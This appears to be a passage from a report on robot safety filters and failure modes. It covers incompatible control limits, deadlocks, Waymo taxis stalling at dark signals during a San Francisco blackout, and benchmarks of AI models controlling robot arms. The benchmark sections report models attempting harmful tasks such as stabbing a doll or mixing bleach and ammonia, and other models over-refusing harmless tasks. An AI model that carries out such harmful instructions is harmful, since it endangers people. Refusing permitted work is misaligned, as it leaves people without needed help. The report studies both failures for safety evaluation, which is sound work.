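Cohen and colleagues prove that upper and lower bounds on quantities the robot can control independently are always compatible. The proof covers the example if the resident stands still, because the two limits then keep the robot's position within a range 0.4 m wide. It doesn't cover a resident who walks, because walking moves one end of that range. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also leaves out the limits of the motors.

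Engineers can easily check one situation, but a robot may encounter any situation within a region. Mousavi and colleagues show how a few spot checks can miss a situation in which no command is permitted. In their example, the situation is a single number between 0 and 3, and the command must lie between 0 and 10. At 0, any command up to 0.625 is permitted, and at 3, any command from 3 to 7. But at 1.5, one condition requires a command of at least 1.5 and the other allows at most 1.36, so no command satisfies both.

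The paper gives conditions under which checking the corners of a region is enough to show that the limits are compatible throughout it. One method is to find a single command that works at every corner, and another is to blend commands that work at different corners. Engineers run these calculations once, before the robot operates. The limits may still be compatible if a check fails.

The resident-and-wall example meets the conditions for blending because its formulas are linear. Engineers would only need to check the case that combines the smallest margins with the fastest walker. For a resident who walks at 1 m/s, with α = 1 per second, the margins must add up to at least 1 m. The limits themselves require another 0.8 m, so the robot needs 1.8 m of free space in addition to its own width, which is probably more than most bathrooms have. Even 1.8 m is enough only at the moment the resident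 starts walking.

Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how close a robot is to having no permitted command. Their *joint-feasibility margin* is the largest amount by which one command can satisfy every condition at once. If it is negative, no command is permitted. In the example, the margin is (0.4 − *w*)/2, which is 0.05 m/s when the resident approaches at *w* = 0.3 m/s and −0.1 m/s when she approaches at 0.6 m/s.

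Yang and He's controller predicts this margin half a second ahead for nine candidate commands. It picks the command closest to the ordinary filter's choice among those that leave enough margin. If none do, it picks the one with the most margin. They tested it on four simulated drones that had to stay apart but within communication range while one reached a ship and stayed near it for 30 seconds.

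In an easy version of the task, the new controller never changed a command. In a harder version, the ordinary filter ran out of permitted commands in all 20 runs, while the new controller finished all 20. The new controller first changed a command one to two seconds before the ordinary filter failed.

The short look ahead brought a large improvement, though only in simulation, and drones that share a task are easier to predict than a resident. The controller also would not help the robot between the resident and the wall, because no command to the robot changes the sum of the margins once it is in the gap, so it needed to avoid entering.

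### What the usual remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to let the filter violate a condition, with a penalty for doing so. *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints* (2025) warns that enforcing several limits together can easily become infeasible, and describes relaxing the conditions with *slack variables*. Each slack variable is the amount by which the filter may violate a condition, and the penalty is meant to keep these amounts small.

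When the resident approaches at 0.6 m/s, the robot must move at 0.4 m/s or more to satisfy the resident limit and at 0.2 m/s or less to satisfy the wall limit. Suppose the penalty for missing either condition is proportional to the square of the miss, and is large enough that the planner's command hardly affects the result. If both penalties have equal weight, the robot moves at 0.3 m/s and misses each condition by 0.1 m/s. If the resident condition has nine times the weight, the robot moves at 0.38 m/s.

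The filter now always finds a solution, but it no longer guarantees either distance. It may even break a limit unnecessarily. Suppose the resident approaches at 0.3 m/s, the planner's command is to stand still, and the filter penalizes a miss nine times as heavily as an equal departure from that command. The filter then chooses 0.09 m/s, although 0.1 m/s would have satisfied both conditions. Kim calls systems that trade safety against other aims "safety-informed" rather than safe.

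In the simulated factory in *EvoPlan* (2026), the robot gave up distance from people to keep moving when the crowd left no path outside a personal zone of 1.2 m. With 50 people walking around, or about one per 24 square metres, it averaged roughly 2.5 collisions per run.

Engineers can instead rank the limits and drop the lowest one when they clash. If the resident ranks above the wall, the robot backs away at 0.4 m/s, then faster as its margin shrinks, and hits the wall about a second later. Ranking is more predictable than slack, but as with ranked rules in planning, the robot may break the lower limit by any amount. That could be serious if the lower limit protected a second resident instead of a wall.

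A third remedy is to ensure that the robot can always carry out a fallback, such as braking or backing out of a room. Engineers choose the fallback, and the filter permits a command only if the robot could still complete the fallback afterwards. The fallback then stays permitted as long as the filter's predictions are right. *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents this backup method as a way to respect safety limits and motor limits together.

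The filter rules out every position from which the chosen fallback would fail, including some where another manoeuvre would have worked. If the fallback is to back out of the room, the filter may forbid the robot to stand between a bed and a wall, where it might have to stand to help someone get up. The check that covers the required actions should therefore include the fallback.

### Permitted commands that lead nowhere

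Suppose an armchair stands between the robot and a resident who needs her medicine, and the planner's command always points straight at her. When the robot reaches the minimum distance from the chair, *h* is zero, so the condition becomes *ḣ* ≥ 0 and the robot may not get any closer. The permitted command nearest to "straight ahead" is to stand still. The filter reports no error, and the robot stays there for as long as the planner sends the same command.

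Control engineers call this a *deadlock*. This robot could still go left or right without breaking a rule, unlike a robot in the deadlocks that Raman and Kress-Gazit describe.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, analysed where robots get stuck in this way. They prove that, for one fixed unsafe area, the filter can add sticking points only at the edge of that area. If the robot can move freely in any direction, these are where the planner's command points straight into the obstacle. Changing α does not remove them, because *h*, and therefore α*h*, is zero there. Engineers can find them in advance by solving an equation.

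Some sticking points do little harm. A small sideways push frees a robot from a *saddle point*, and sensor noise would often provide that push. Other sticking points are stable, so a robot that starts nearby ends up there and returns after a small push. Mestres and colleagues give an example of an obstacle that creates stable sticking points whichever rule the planner uses to choose commands, provided that rule would otherwise bring the robot to its goal. They also show that a filter can make a robot circle forever or move further and further away.

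The fix usually belongs in the planner, which can send the robot around the chair. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) mentions another approach, in which a learned model predicts how long the robot will be stuck and adjusts α at run time. This may keep the robot from reaching a point where it gets stuck, but the result of Mestres and colleagues implies that it can't remove that point.

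Engineers can also look for deadlocks in the records of a working robot. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures freezing as the percentage of time steps at which the robot's speed is zero. For a required action with a deadline, the longest single stop probably matters more. A robot frozen for 5% of a ten-minute task may have made thirty harmless one-second stops or a single thirty-second stop. Recording the planner's command also helps engineers tell a stuck robot from one that has nothing to do.

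### Distance limits that forbid the task

A robot cannot wash or lift a person from half a metre away. Washing requires a distance of zero, where *h* is −0.5 m, but the filter is designed to keep *h* from going below zero. A filter that works reliably will therefore prevent the robot from ever washing anyone. In the terms used for written rules, the limit is over-restrictive.

Engineers can find this fault by working out the positions the robot must reach for each required action and calculating *h* there for every limit. If any value is negative, changing α or using a better planner won't make the action possible. Compatibility checks miss this fault because the robot always has a permitted command, such as waiting 0.5 m from the bed. The deadlock analysis of Mestres and colleagues doesn't address it either, because they assume that the goal lies inside the safe area.

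The distance limit then needs an exception for the task, which limits the speed and force of contact instead. Robot standards already contain contact limits that could serve as a starting point. There is less evidence for this kind of work than for keeping clear of people. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, lists weak formal support for long, contact-heavy tasks among the field's persistent gaps.

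The exception should last until something else is safely supporting the resident, even if the lifting task has ended. Suppose the robot is holding her halfway between her bed and a wheelchair when the software ends the task, perhaps because she has said "stop". If the exception ends too, the distance limit applies again, with *h* at −0.5 m. With α = 1 per second, the condition then requires the distance to grow by at least 0.5 m/s, so the nearest permitted command is to let go of her and move away.

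### The freezing robot problem

Researchers encountered these failures in robots moving through crowds long before care robots made them urgent. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the "freezing robot problem". Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops moving.

Some researchers tried to make robots' predictions of people's movements more precise, because with vague predictions, the places where each person might be soon filled the room and left no clear path. Trautman and Krause argued that this would not be enough, because the planners assumed people would walk the same way whether or not a robot was there. In a real crowd, people make room for each other, and a planner that leaves this out fails to find most of the available paths.

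*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea in 488 completed runs in a university cafeteria. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor between the buffet and the pizza counter at lunchtime. Diners hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat.

A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, at which point an operator stopped the robot. The results for the planners were:

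| Method | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Expects people to cooperate | 89 | 28% |
| Expects cooperation and predicts where people are heading | 108 | 19% |

The planner that ignored cooperation often moved along the walls looking for a free path, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to do that safely. Trautman and colleagues also tested a simple reactive planner that drove straight ahead and slowed down or stopped for anyone in the way. It was never unsafe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out.

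The comparison has weaknesses. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved. The reactive planner also could not steer around anyone. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the self-driving planners failed consistently, while people steering the robot by remote control stayed safe throughout.

Simulated robots now cope with much denser crowds. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a robot by trial and error in a simulated 3 m by 3 m area with 11 to 16 people, then tested it with up to 21, or 2.33 people per square metre. The robot rarely froze and reached its goal in more than 99% of runs, but it did so without a collision in only 86% of runs. An older geometric method froze often, though it had few collisions. The new robot's collision rate of roughly one run in seven would be far too high among frail people.

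In Kim's simulation with 20 moving obstacles, adding a safety filter cut one trained robot's collision rate from 19.4% to 10.8%. Kim suggests that some of the remaining collisions could be due to limits that became incompatible and to running the filter in discrete time steps.

Zhu and colleagues instead have the robot pick a group of people going its way and follow them. They report less freezing in simulation than with earlier methods, and they ran the robot in a public museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka without retraining it. But evidence from real crowds is still limited. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) illustrates its real-world test with one collision-free run in an exhibition venue and says broader field studies are still needed.

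Methods that rely on people to make room may also work less well in a care home than in a museum. A resident with a walking frame may be unable to step aside, and one with dementia may not understand what the robot is about to do. If a resident has fallen across a corridor, the robot may have to pass close to her to fetch help, and there is nobody walking that way for it to follow.

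## Driverless taxis that stopped at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some of the cars had stopped because they were waiting for a person to confirm that they could go, unlike a robot that freezes in a crowd because it cannot find a clear path.

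### The rule for unlit signals

Waymo (2026) explained the design in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state bodies that regulate driverless taxis. In outline:

1. The car recognizes that the signal is unlit and treats the junction as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn.
2. If the car is unsure whether to proceed, it asks a remote worker for confirmation.
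3. It waits until a worker answers.

The remote workers give the cars guidance or send them commands without taking direct control, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026).

Waymo introduced the confirmation check out of caution during its early deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post it published three days after the outage. The check had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

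As Waymo describes it, the third step has no time limit. The rule would still pass a check for over-restriction, because a worker might answer at once. But the car is certain to clear the junction only if a worker always answers promptly.

That assumption was usually true. However, unlike the assumption that a resident will get dressed within half an hour, it can become false because of the cars that rely on it. Each request can lengthen the wait for the next car, so analyzing a single car would not reveal the problem.

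### How a queue turns the check into a block

Waymo's two accounts do not give the number of requests or the time a worker needs to answer each one, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 400 cars are in the blackout area, and each needs one confirmation for every 10 minutes it spends driving. Ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per answer, so they can answer 20 requests a minute.

When the lights go out, the cars send 40 requests a minute, and the queue at first grows by about 20 cars a minute. It doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It settles when the cars that are still moving send exactly as many requests as the workers can answer. If *N* is the number of cars, *T* the driving time between requests, *C* the number of answers per minute and *W* the number of cars waiting, then:

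(*N* − *W*) / *T* = *C*, so *W* = *N* − *CT*

Here *W* is 400 − 20 × 10 = 200, so half the cars are standing still at any moment, and each request takes 200 / 20 = 10 minutes. The formula holds only when there are enough cars to overload the workers. With fewer cars, requests hardly wait.

| Cars in the area (illustrative) | Requests per minute at first | Cars stopped once the queue settles | Time per request |
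|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 or 1 | 30 seconds |
| 100 | 10 | About 5 | About 30 seconds |
| 300 | 30 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 400 | 40 | 200 | 10 minutes |

Each car waits ten times as long when there are 300 cars instead of 100. No car breaks its rule and no worker makes a mistake, so a test on one car, or even on 100, would not reveal the problem.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo had explained the jams. He suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of workers would cause. He also noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others. If a worker answers a blocked car's request first, that car still can't move until the one in front of it does.

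CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stops to a loss of mobile-phone service, which would have cut the cars off from the remote workers. In its filing, Waymo attributes them to the surge in requests and does not mention a loss of service. Both could have happened, but Waymo's explanation is more detailed and seems more likely to account for most of the delays.

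Accounts of the staffing also differ. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, while CBS News reports that about 70 were available at any given time. If CBS News is right, there was one worker on duty for roughly 43 cars. That may be enough when most cars need no help, but it leaves few workers to spare when many cars need help at once.

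### What the stalled cars blocked

Waymo reported 1,593 stops that day among the 829 cars it operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., or about two stops per car. The state's definition covers stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says the figure also includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and said that more than 1,500 had stalled.

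*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts incidents by combining calls to the emergency and non-emergency lines with reports from fire department leaders and transit drivers. The agency merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out complaints that gave no specific location. It says this is an undercount because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork.

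| What was counted | Number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stops of two minutes or more (Waymo) | 1,593 | Includes stops unrelated to dark signals |
| Cars that someone had to retrieve or move (Waymo and city agencies) | About 63 | Includes cars parked out of the way |
| Incidents reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight (SFMTA) | 42 | Misses incidents nobody reported |
| Incidents reported on the previous Saturday (SFMTA) | 6 | Only one day for comparison |
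| Incidents in fire department dispatch records (SFMTA) | 3 | Misses incidents nobody recorded |

Sources differ slightly on the number of retrievals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 and first responders made two more. The city found at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

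The three fire department incidents show the harm most clearly. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At about 5:40 p.m., another Waymo blocked a fire department unit on its way to an active fire in Chinatown. The other incident happened at the burning substation, where firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews. The first crew arrived there at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the queue probably doesn't explain that case.

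Seven of the 42 reports described Waymo cars blocking vehicles run by Muni, the city's transit system, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage.

First responders can phone a Waymo hotline to have a car moved, but this backup failed at the same time as the cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the hotline, most of that time on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in remote requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline. The hotline was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same overloaded company.

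Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. City reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo stopped taking passengers. Presumably some cars were still stuck, and others had to cross the same dark junctions to return to the depot. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the mayor texting Waymo's chief executive about blocked locations. The chief executive replied at 8:24 p.m. that all of them were clear.

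### Waymo's fix

Waymo's two main changes were an internal alert that warns staff when requests about unlit signals suddenly increase, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars request confirmation less often. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, as saying that cars informed of a regional outage do not need to request confirmation at all at a dark light.

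In the invented example, suppose the blackout notice makes each car send a request once every 40 minutes of driving instead of every 10. The 400 cars then send about 10 requests a minute, and the ten workers can answer nearly all of them straight away. The company could instead hire more workers. It would need 17 to keep each request to two minutes, because the cars would then send 400 / (10 + 2), or about 33, requests a minute. Waymo also told city supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but did not say by how many people.

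Asking less often is probably the better repair, because it still works if the fleet grows or the workers are busy. But it depends on Waymo recognizing the blackout, and neither change provides a fallback for a car whose request goes unanswered. In the rule language used for care robots, the confirmation rule needs a "within" clause and an "otherwise" clause. For example, a car that has waited one minute could leave the junction and park if its path is clear.

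Smith questions whether stopping in a lane should count as a safe fallback. Under the standard industry classification, a level 4 car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help, but he argues that this term needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in live traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably level 3.

### What regulators changed

Officials first responded by asking questions. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wanted federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

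At a hearing in March, Waymo would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software. New state rules now require part of what the city requested. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The DMV will collect data on cars that become immobilized, and it can limit the size of a company's fleet.

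These rules make getting out of the way a required action with a deadline. They could clash with a confirmation rule. If a car in an emergency zone must wait 10 minutes for permission to cross a dark junction, it cannot leave promptly without breaking the confirmation rule, so companies should test the two together.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic around San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks. According to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), they blocked lanes and trapped shuttles full of people trying to leave. The mayor then asked the state to require companies to prove, before large-scale deployment, that they could clear disabled cars quickly and cope with surges in traffic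 and demand.

In October, California adopted a law that will fine companies whose cars obstruct first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Infobae adds that companies will need local technicians and must tell cities where their cars are during widespread failures. The law takes effect in July 2028. Thirty minutes is a long time for an ambulance to wait, although the DMV will set separate response times.

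In November, the DMV barred Waymo from state freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The company linked the order to encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The same week, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had repaired the block it found, but its cars then stopped for other reasons, including fireworks crowds and floods, where a blackout notice would not have helped.

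### Other cases of blocked emergency vehicles

The problem predates 2025. In the months before August 2023, city transport and fire officials documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides, notes that Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, did not disclose how long its incidents lasted.

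KQED reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. That July, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. The agency had documented multiple instances of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares and traffic cones. The letter gives no total and does not separate cars that stopped from cars that drove where they should not have.

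These sources cannot be combined into a rate of obstruction. The San Francisco officials were looking for obstructions of any kind, the Austin case made the news because of the shooting, and the federal letter uses selected examples to support a demand. None of them gives the number of incidents per mile driven or per emergency scene encountered. They do show that obstruction happens repeatedly, in more than one city and without a blackout.

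### When moving caused the harm

Simply making driverless cars less willing to stop would be a mistake, because moving can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then followed a rule to pull over after a collision and dragged her along the road, because she was trapped underneath. According to Cyprus Mail, regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations.

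A stalled car should often pull over, and doing so at a dark junction would have let the ambulance through. But for the Cruise car, staying still was the safe choice. A rule to clear the road therefore needs an exception for when someone may be under or touching the car, and the car has to be able to detect this. Removing restrictions, or adding a general duty to keep moving, would make accidents like the Cruise one more likely.

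### What incidents can and cannot show

The blackout revealed problems that checking the rules before deployment would probably have missed. The rule was written for one car, and the fault appeared only when hundreds of cars shared the same workers. The hotline failed under the same load. Engineers can now add a required action for this event, perhaps "when every signal in a district goes dark, each car clears the junction within two minutes". They would need to test it on a simulated fleet with a limited number of workers. SFMTA also wants companies to rehearse emergencies with city agencies, including on the road if an agency asks.

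Incident reports cannot show whether the confirmation check was worth having, because people report cars that block ambulances but not cars that avoided a cyclist by waiting ten seconds. Suppose workers answered 10,000 requests and told the car to wait in 20 of them. If two of those 20 cars would otherwise have crashed, removing the check would have caused two crashes. If none would have crashed, the check only caused delay. The published figures are compatible with both cases.

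Waymo told KQED that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is right, the cars' overall caution is compatible with a good safety record, but the figure covers all their driving and does not show the effect of the confirmation check alone.

A company could measure the check's value more directly by having each car record, before the worker answers, what it would have done on its own. The check added only a delay if the worker's answer matched the car's choice. When they differed, engineers could replay the scene in simulation to see whether the car's choice would have caused a crash. This method would miss cases in which the car and the worker were both wrong, but it would give the company a count of useful interventions, which incident reports lack.

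## Robots run by AI models: telling refusal from inability

Waymo's engineers wrote the confirmation rule themselves, so they could change it once it caused trouble. A robot run by a general AI model may refuse a task that no written rule forbids, because the model learned caution in training. It may also try the task and fail, for example by dropping a cup. A test for over-restriction has to distinguish refusals from failed attempts.

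### Where refusals come from

Many of these robots rely on a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six such models on a simulated robot arm. Each model was given an instruction, camera images and a list of skills such as pick, place and pour. It called one skill at a time, motion-planning software moved the arm, and the model received the result before making its next call. It could also speak to the operator or stop.

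Other systems let the model command the position of the gripper or the angle of each joint. A *vision-language-action model* turns images and an instruction directly into movements, and it may have no way to express a refusal in words.

A refusal can come from the model's training, from written principles that developers add to its instructions, such as a warning not to act on unclear requests, or from a separate checker that examines the plan before the robot moves. The robot's logs need to record which of these stopped the task, because the repair could be more training, new wording or a different threshold in the checker, depending on the source.

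### Matched tasks

Suppose a care robot has to hand a resident her evening pills. The matched hazardous task has the same room, instruction and movements, but the label on the pill box has another resident's name.

| What the robot does | The pills are hers | The pills are someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Hands them over | Success | Unsafe compliance |
| Declines | False refusal | Justified refusal |
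| Tries but drops them | Lack of skill | Unsafe attempt that failed |
| Asks a carer | Possibly a needless delay | Usually acceptable |

A single refusal rate omits most of the information in this table. Suppose two robots each face 100 hazardous tasks and 100 safe ones. The first declines 50 of the hazardous tasks and none of the safe ones, and the second does the reverse. Both refuse 25% of their tasks, but only the second withholds pills from residents who should have them.

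*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, uses an AI judge to label responses as over-refusal, justified refusal or no refusal. Tests of robots need more labels, because "no refusal" would cover both a robot that hands over the pills and one that tries to but drops them.

Matched tasks also help when a robot can't explain itself. Suppose it completes a share *s* of the safe tasks and a share *u* of the hazardous ones, and the movements are equally hard. The share of hazardous tasks that it avoided for some reason other than clumsiness is then roughly

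1 − *u*/*s*

*HazardArena* (2026) reports such a comparison on a real robot, with five families of matched tasks and 100 trials per condition. After training on safe tasks only, a vision-language-action model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones, an avoidance rate of about 14%. After training that included refusals, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the hazardous ones, an avoidance rate of about 99%.

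Success on the safe tasks did not fall, so there is no sign that the training caused false refusals. But the robot still failed more than half of those tasks, and the success rate alone does not show whether any of the failures were refusals. *HazardArena* also warns that in long tasks a robot may begin a dangerous procedure and fail to finish only because its grip slips.

### RoboHarm

Robocurve, an organisation that tests robots, published the RoboHarm benchmark in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, three AI systems controlled the same kind of physical robot arm and received instructions for five dangerous tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a screwdriver into a toaster, placing a power bank in water, and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup.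 Each system received each instruction 20 times, for a total of 300 trials.

| System | Trials | Safety refusals | Attempts | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 0 | 71 | 6 |
| Total | 300 | 22 | 248 | 100 |

All 20 of Fable's refusals were on the doll task. MolmoAct2's failures can't be read as safety decisions, even though its result in the last column looks the safest. It is a vision-language-action model with no language-based way to refuse, as Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* points out. In 29 trials, it neither refused nor made an attempt that the reviewers counted.

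MolmoAct2 had also completed none of 100 trials on Robocurve's StationeryBench eight days earlier. Using that result as a rough substitute for a matched safe task makes *s* zero, so the formula gives no answer, and the system may not have avoided anything.

Twenty-five trials ended because the arm overheated. Robocurve counted 22 of these as failed attempts, which is reasonable in a test of willingness to do harm. A test of required actions would need a separate category for such trials, because overheating stopped the robot, rather than caution or a lack of skill.

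RoboHarm has no safe tasks, so it cannot measure false refusal. For example, it doesn't show whether Fable would also have refused to slice the loaf of bread that lay near the doll.

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the surviving documentation does not fully establish which appliances had power or what the containers held. A screwdriver in an unplugged toaster is harmless, but a robot that cannot see the plug would still be right to refuse, so testers should judge a refusal by the information available to the robot.

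### From text to a physical robot

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) used the same five tasks to compare models' text answers with their behaviour when controlling a robot. Seven models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for step-by-step instructions, and 84% of the time when the prompt put the model in charge of a robot and asked for its plan. In simulation, where the models saw camera images and commanded the grippers, refusal fell to 19%, and it was 18% when the prompt also named the objects.

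Six of the models then controlled physical arms. They refused 18% of 612 trials in which they commanded gripper positions. Three of them also commanded joint angles in another 252 trials and refused 41%, compared with 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its physical trials, so its text results would not have predicted how it behaved when controlling a robot.

A model can also seem willing to do something dangerous because it fails to recognize the danger. Models most often failed to refuse because they misidentified the object. GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll as a doll. In other trials, the model named the object correctly but did not work out what would happen. In the 174 burner trials where a model complied, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. In three other attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll and stabbed it anyway. A stricter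 rule might help in those three cases, but it would do little for a model that doesn't recognize the danger.

### The toaster that might be plugged in

When GPT-6 Astra commanded joint angles on the physical robot, it refused half of its toaster trials, saying it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged ...". Such doubts were common. In 35 of the 69 refusals that models made on the doll task before moving, their reason was that the doll might be a real infant.

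The doubt about the toaster is a good reason not to push a screwdriver into it, but the same doubt could stop a robot from cleaning a toaster that is unplugged and cold. An ordinary camera may show the plug, but it does not measure temperature, so the robot might never meet its condition. If cleaning the toaster were a required action, the condition would be over-restrictive, even though nobody had written it down. The robot would need a way to check, such as using a temperature sensor or asking the resident.

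Sun and colleagues used only unsafe tasks, so their results don't show whether Astra would refuse to clean a cold toaster. Researchers could run a matched test, asking Astra to clean one first with a temperature reading and the plug visible, then with both hidden. If Astra refused only when they were hidden, it would be responding to the evidence. Refusing both times would probably mean it was reacting to toasters in general.

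### Harmless tasks that models left undone

Some 2026 studies did include harmless tasks. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models, each controlling a robot in a simulated patient room. They wrote 270 harmful instructions with the help of AI models and had another model rewrite each one as a harmless instruction that the robot could carry out. On average, the 72 models gave responses that violated medical ethics to 54.4% of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones.

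Across all 72 models, violation rates had no significant correlation with rates of refusing harmless instructions. Within both the Claude and Gemini families, however, versions with fewer violations refused more of these instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them.

The 11.9% includes only explicit refusals. It excludes cases where a model did part of the task or waited for a confirmation it didn't need, because these fell below the cut-off.

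The scoring also might miss a robot's failure to act in an emergency. One harmful instruction tells the robot to ignore a sounding alarm. Refusing is right but not enough, because somebody still has to act on the alarm. Under the scoring guide, a clear and well-justified refusal earns the best mark, so a robot that refused and then stood still might pass.

Alt used 11 laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction sounds innocent but the scene contains a hazard. Each task also has a harmless version, such as one with a wooden spoon in place of a knife. Ten tasks have a third version with a safe way to do the job, such as putting the knife on a clear strip of worktop instead of in a child's toy box. There were 11,480 episodes. The rate of unsafe actions on the hazardous tasks rose from 14% in text to 47% in the robot simulator, and three models with downloadable weights accounted for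 the increase.

The table shows what happened when the models controlled the robot step by step. Alt gives only a range for the harmless tasks that the last four models left undone.

| Model | Harmless tasks left undone | Safe way available: took it | Safe way available: declined or asked | Safe way available: acted unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 16% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 16% | 84% | 0% |
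| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9–12% | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 9–12% | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9–12% | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9–12% | 23% | 11% | 66% |

A benchmark that counted only unsafe actions would rank the two GPT models first. But they left more harmless tasks undone than the other models did, and they took the safe way less often.

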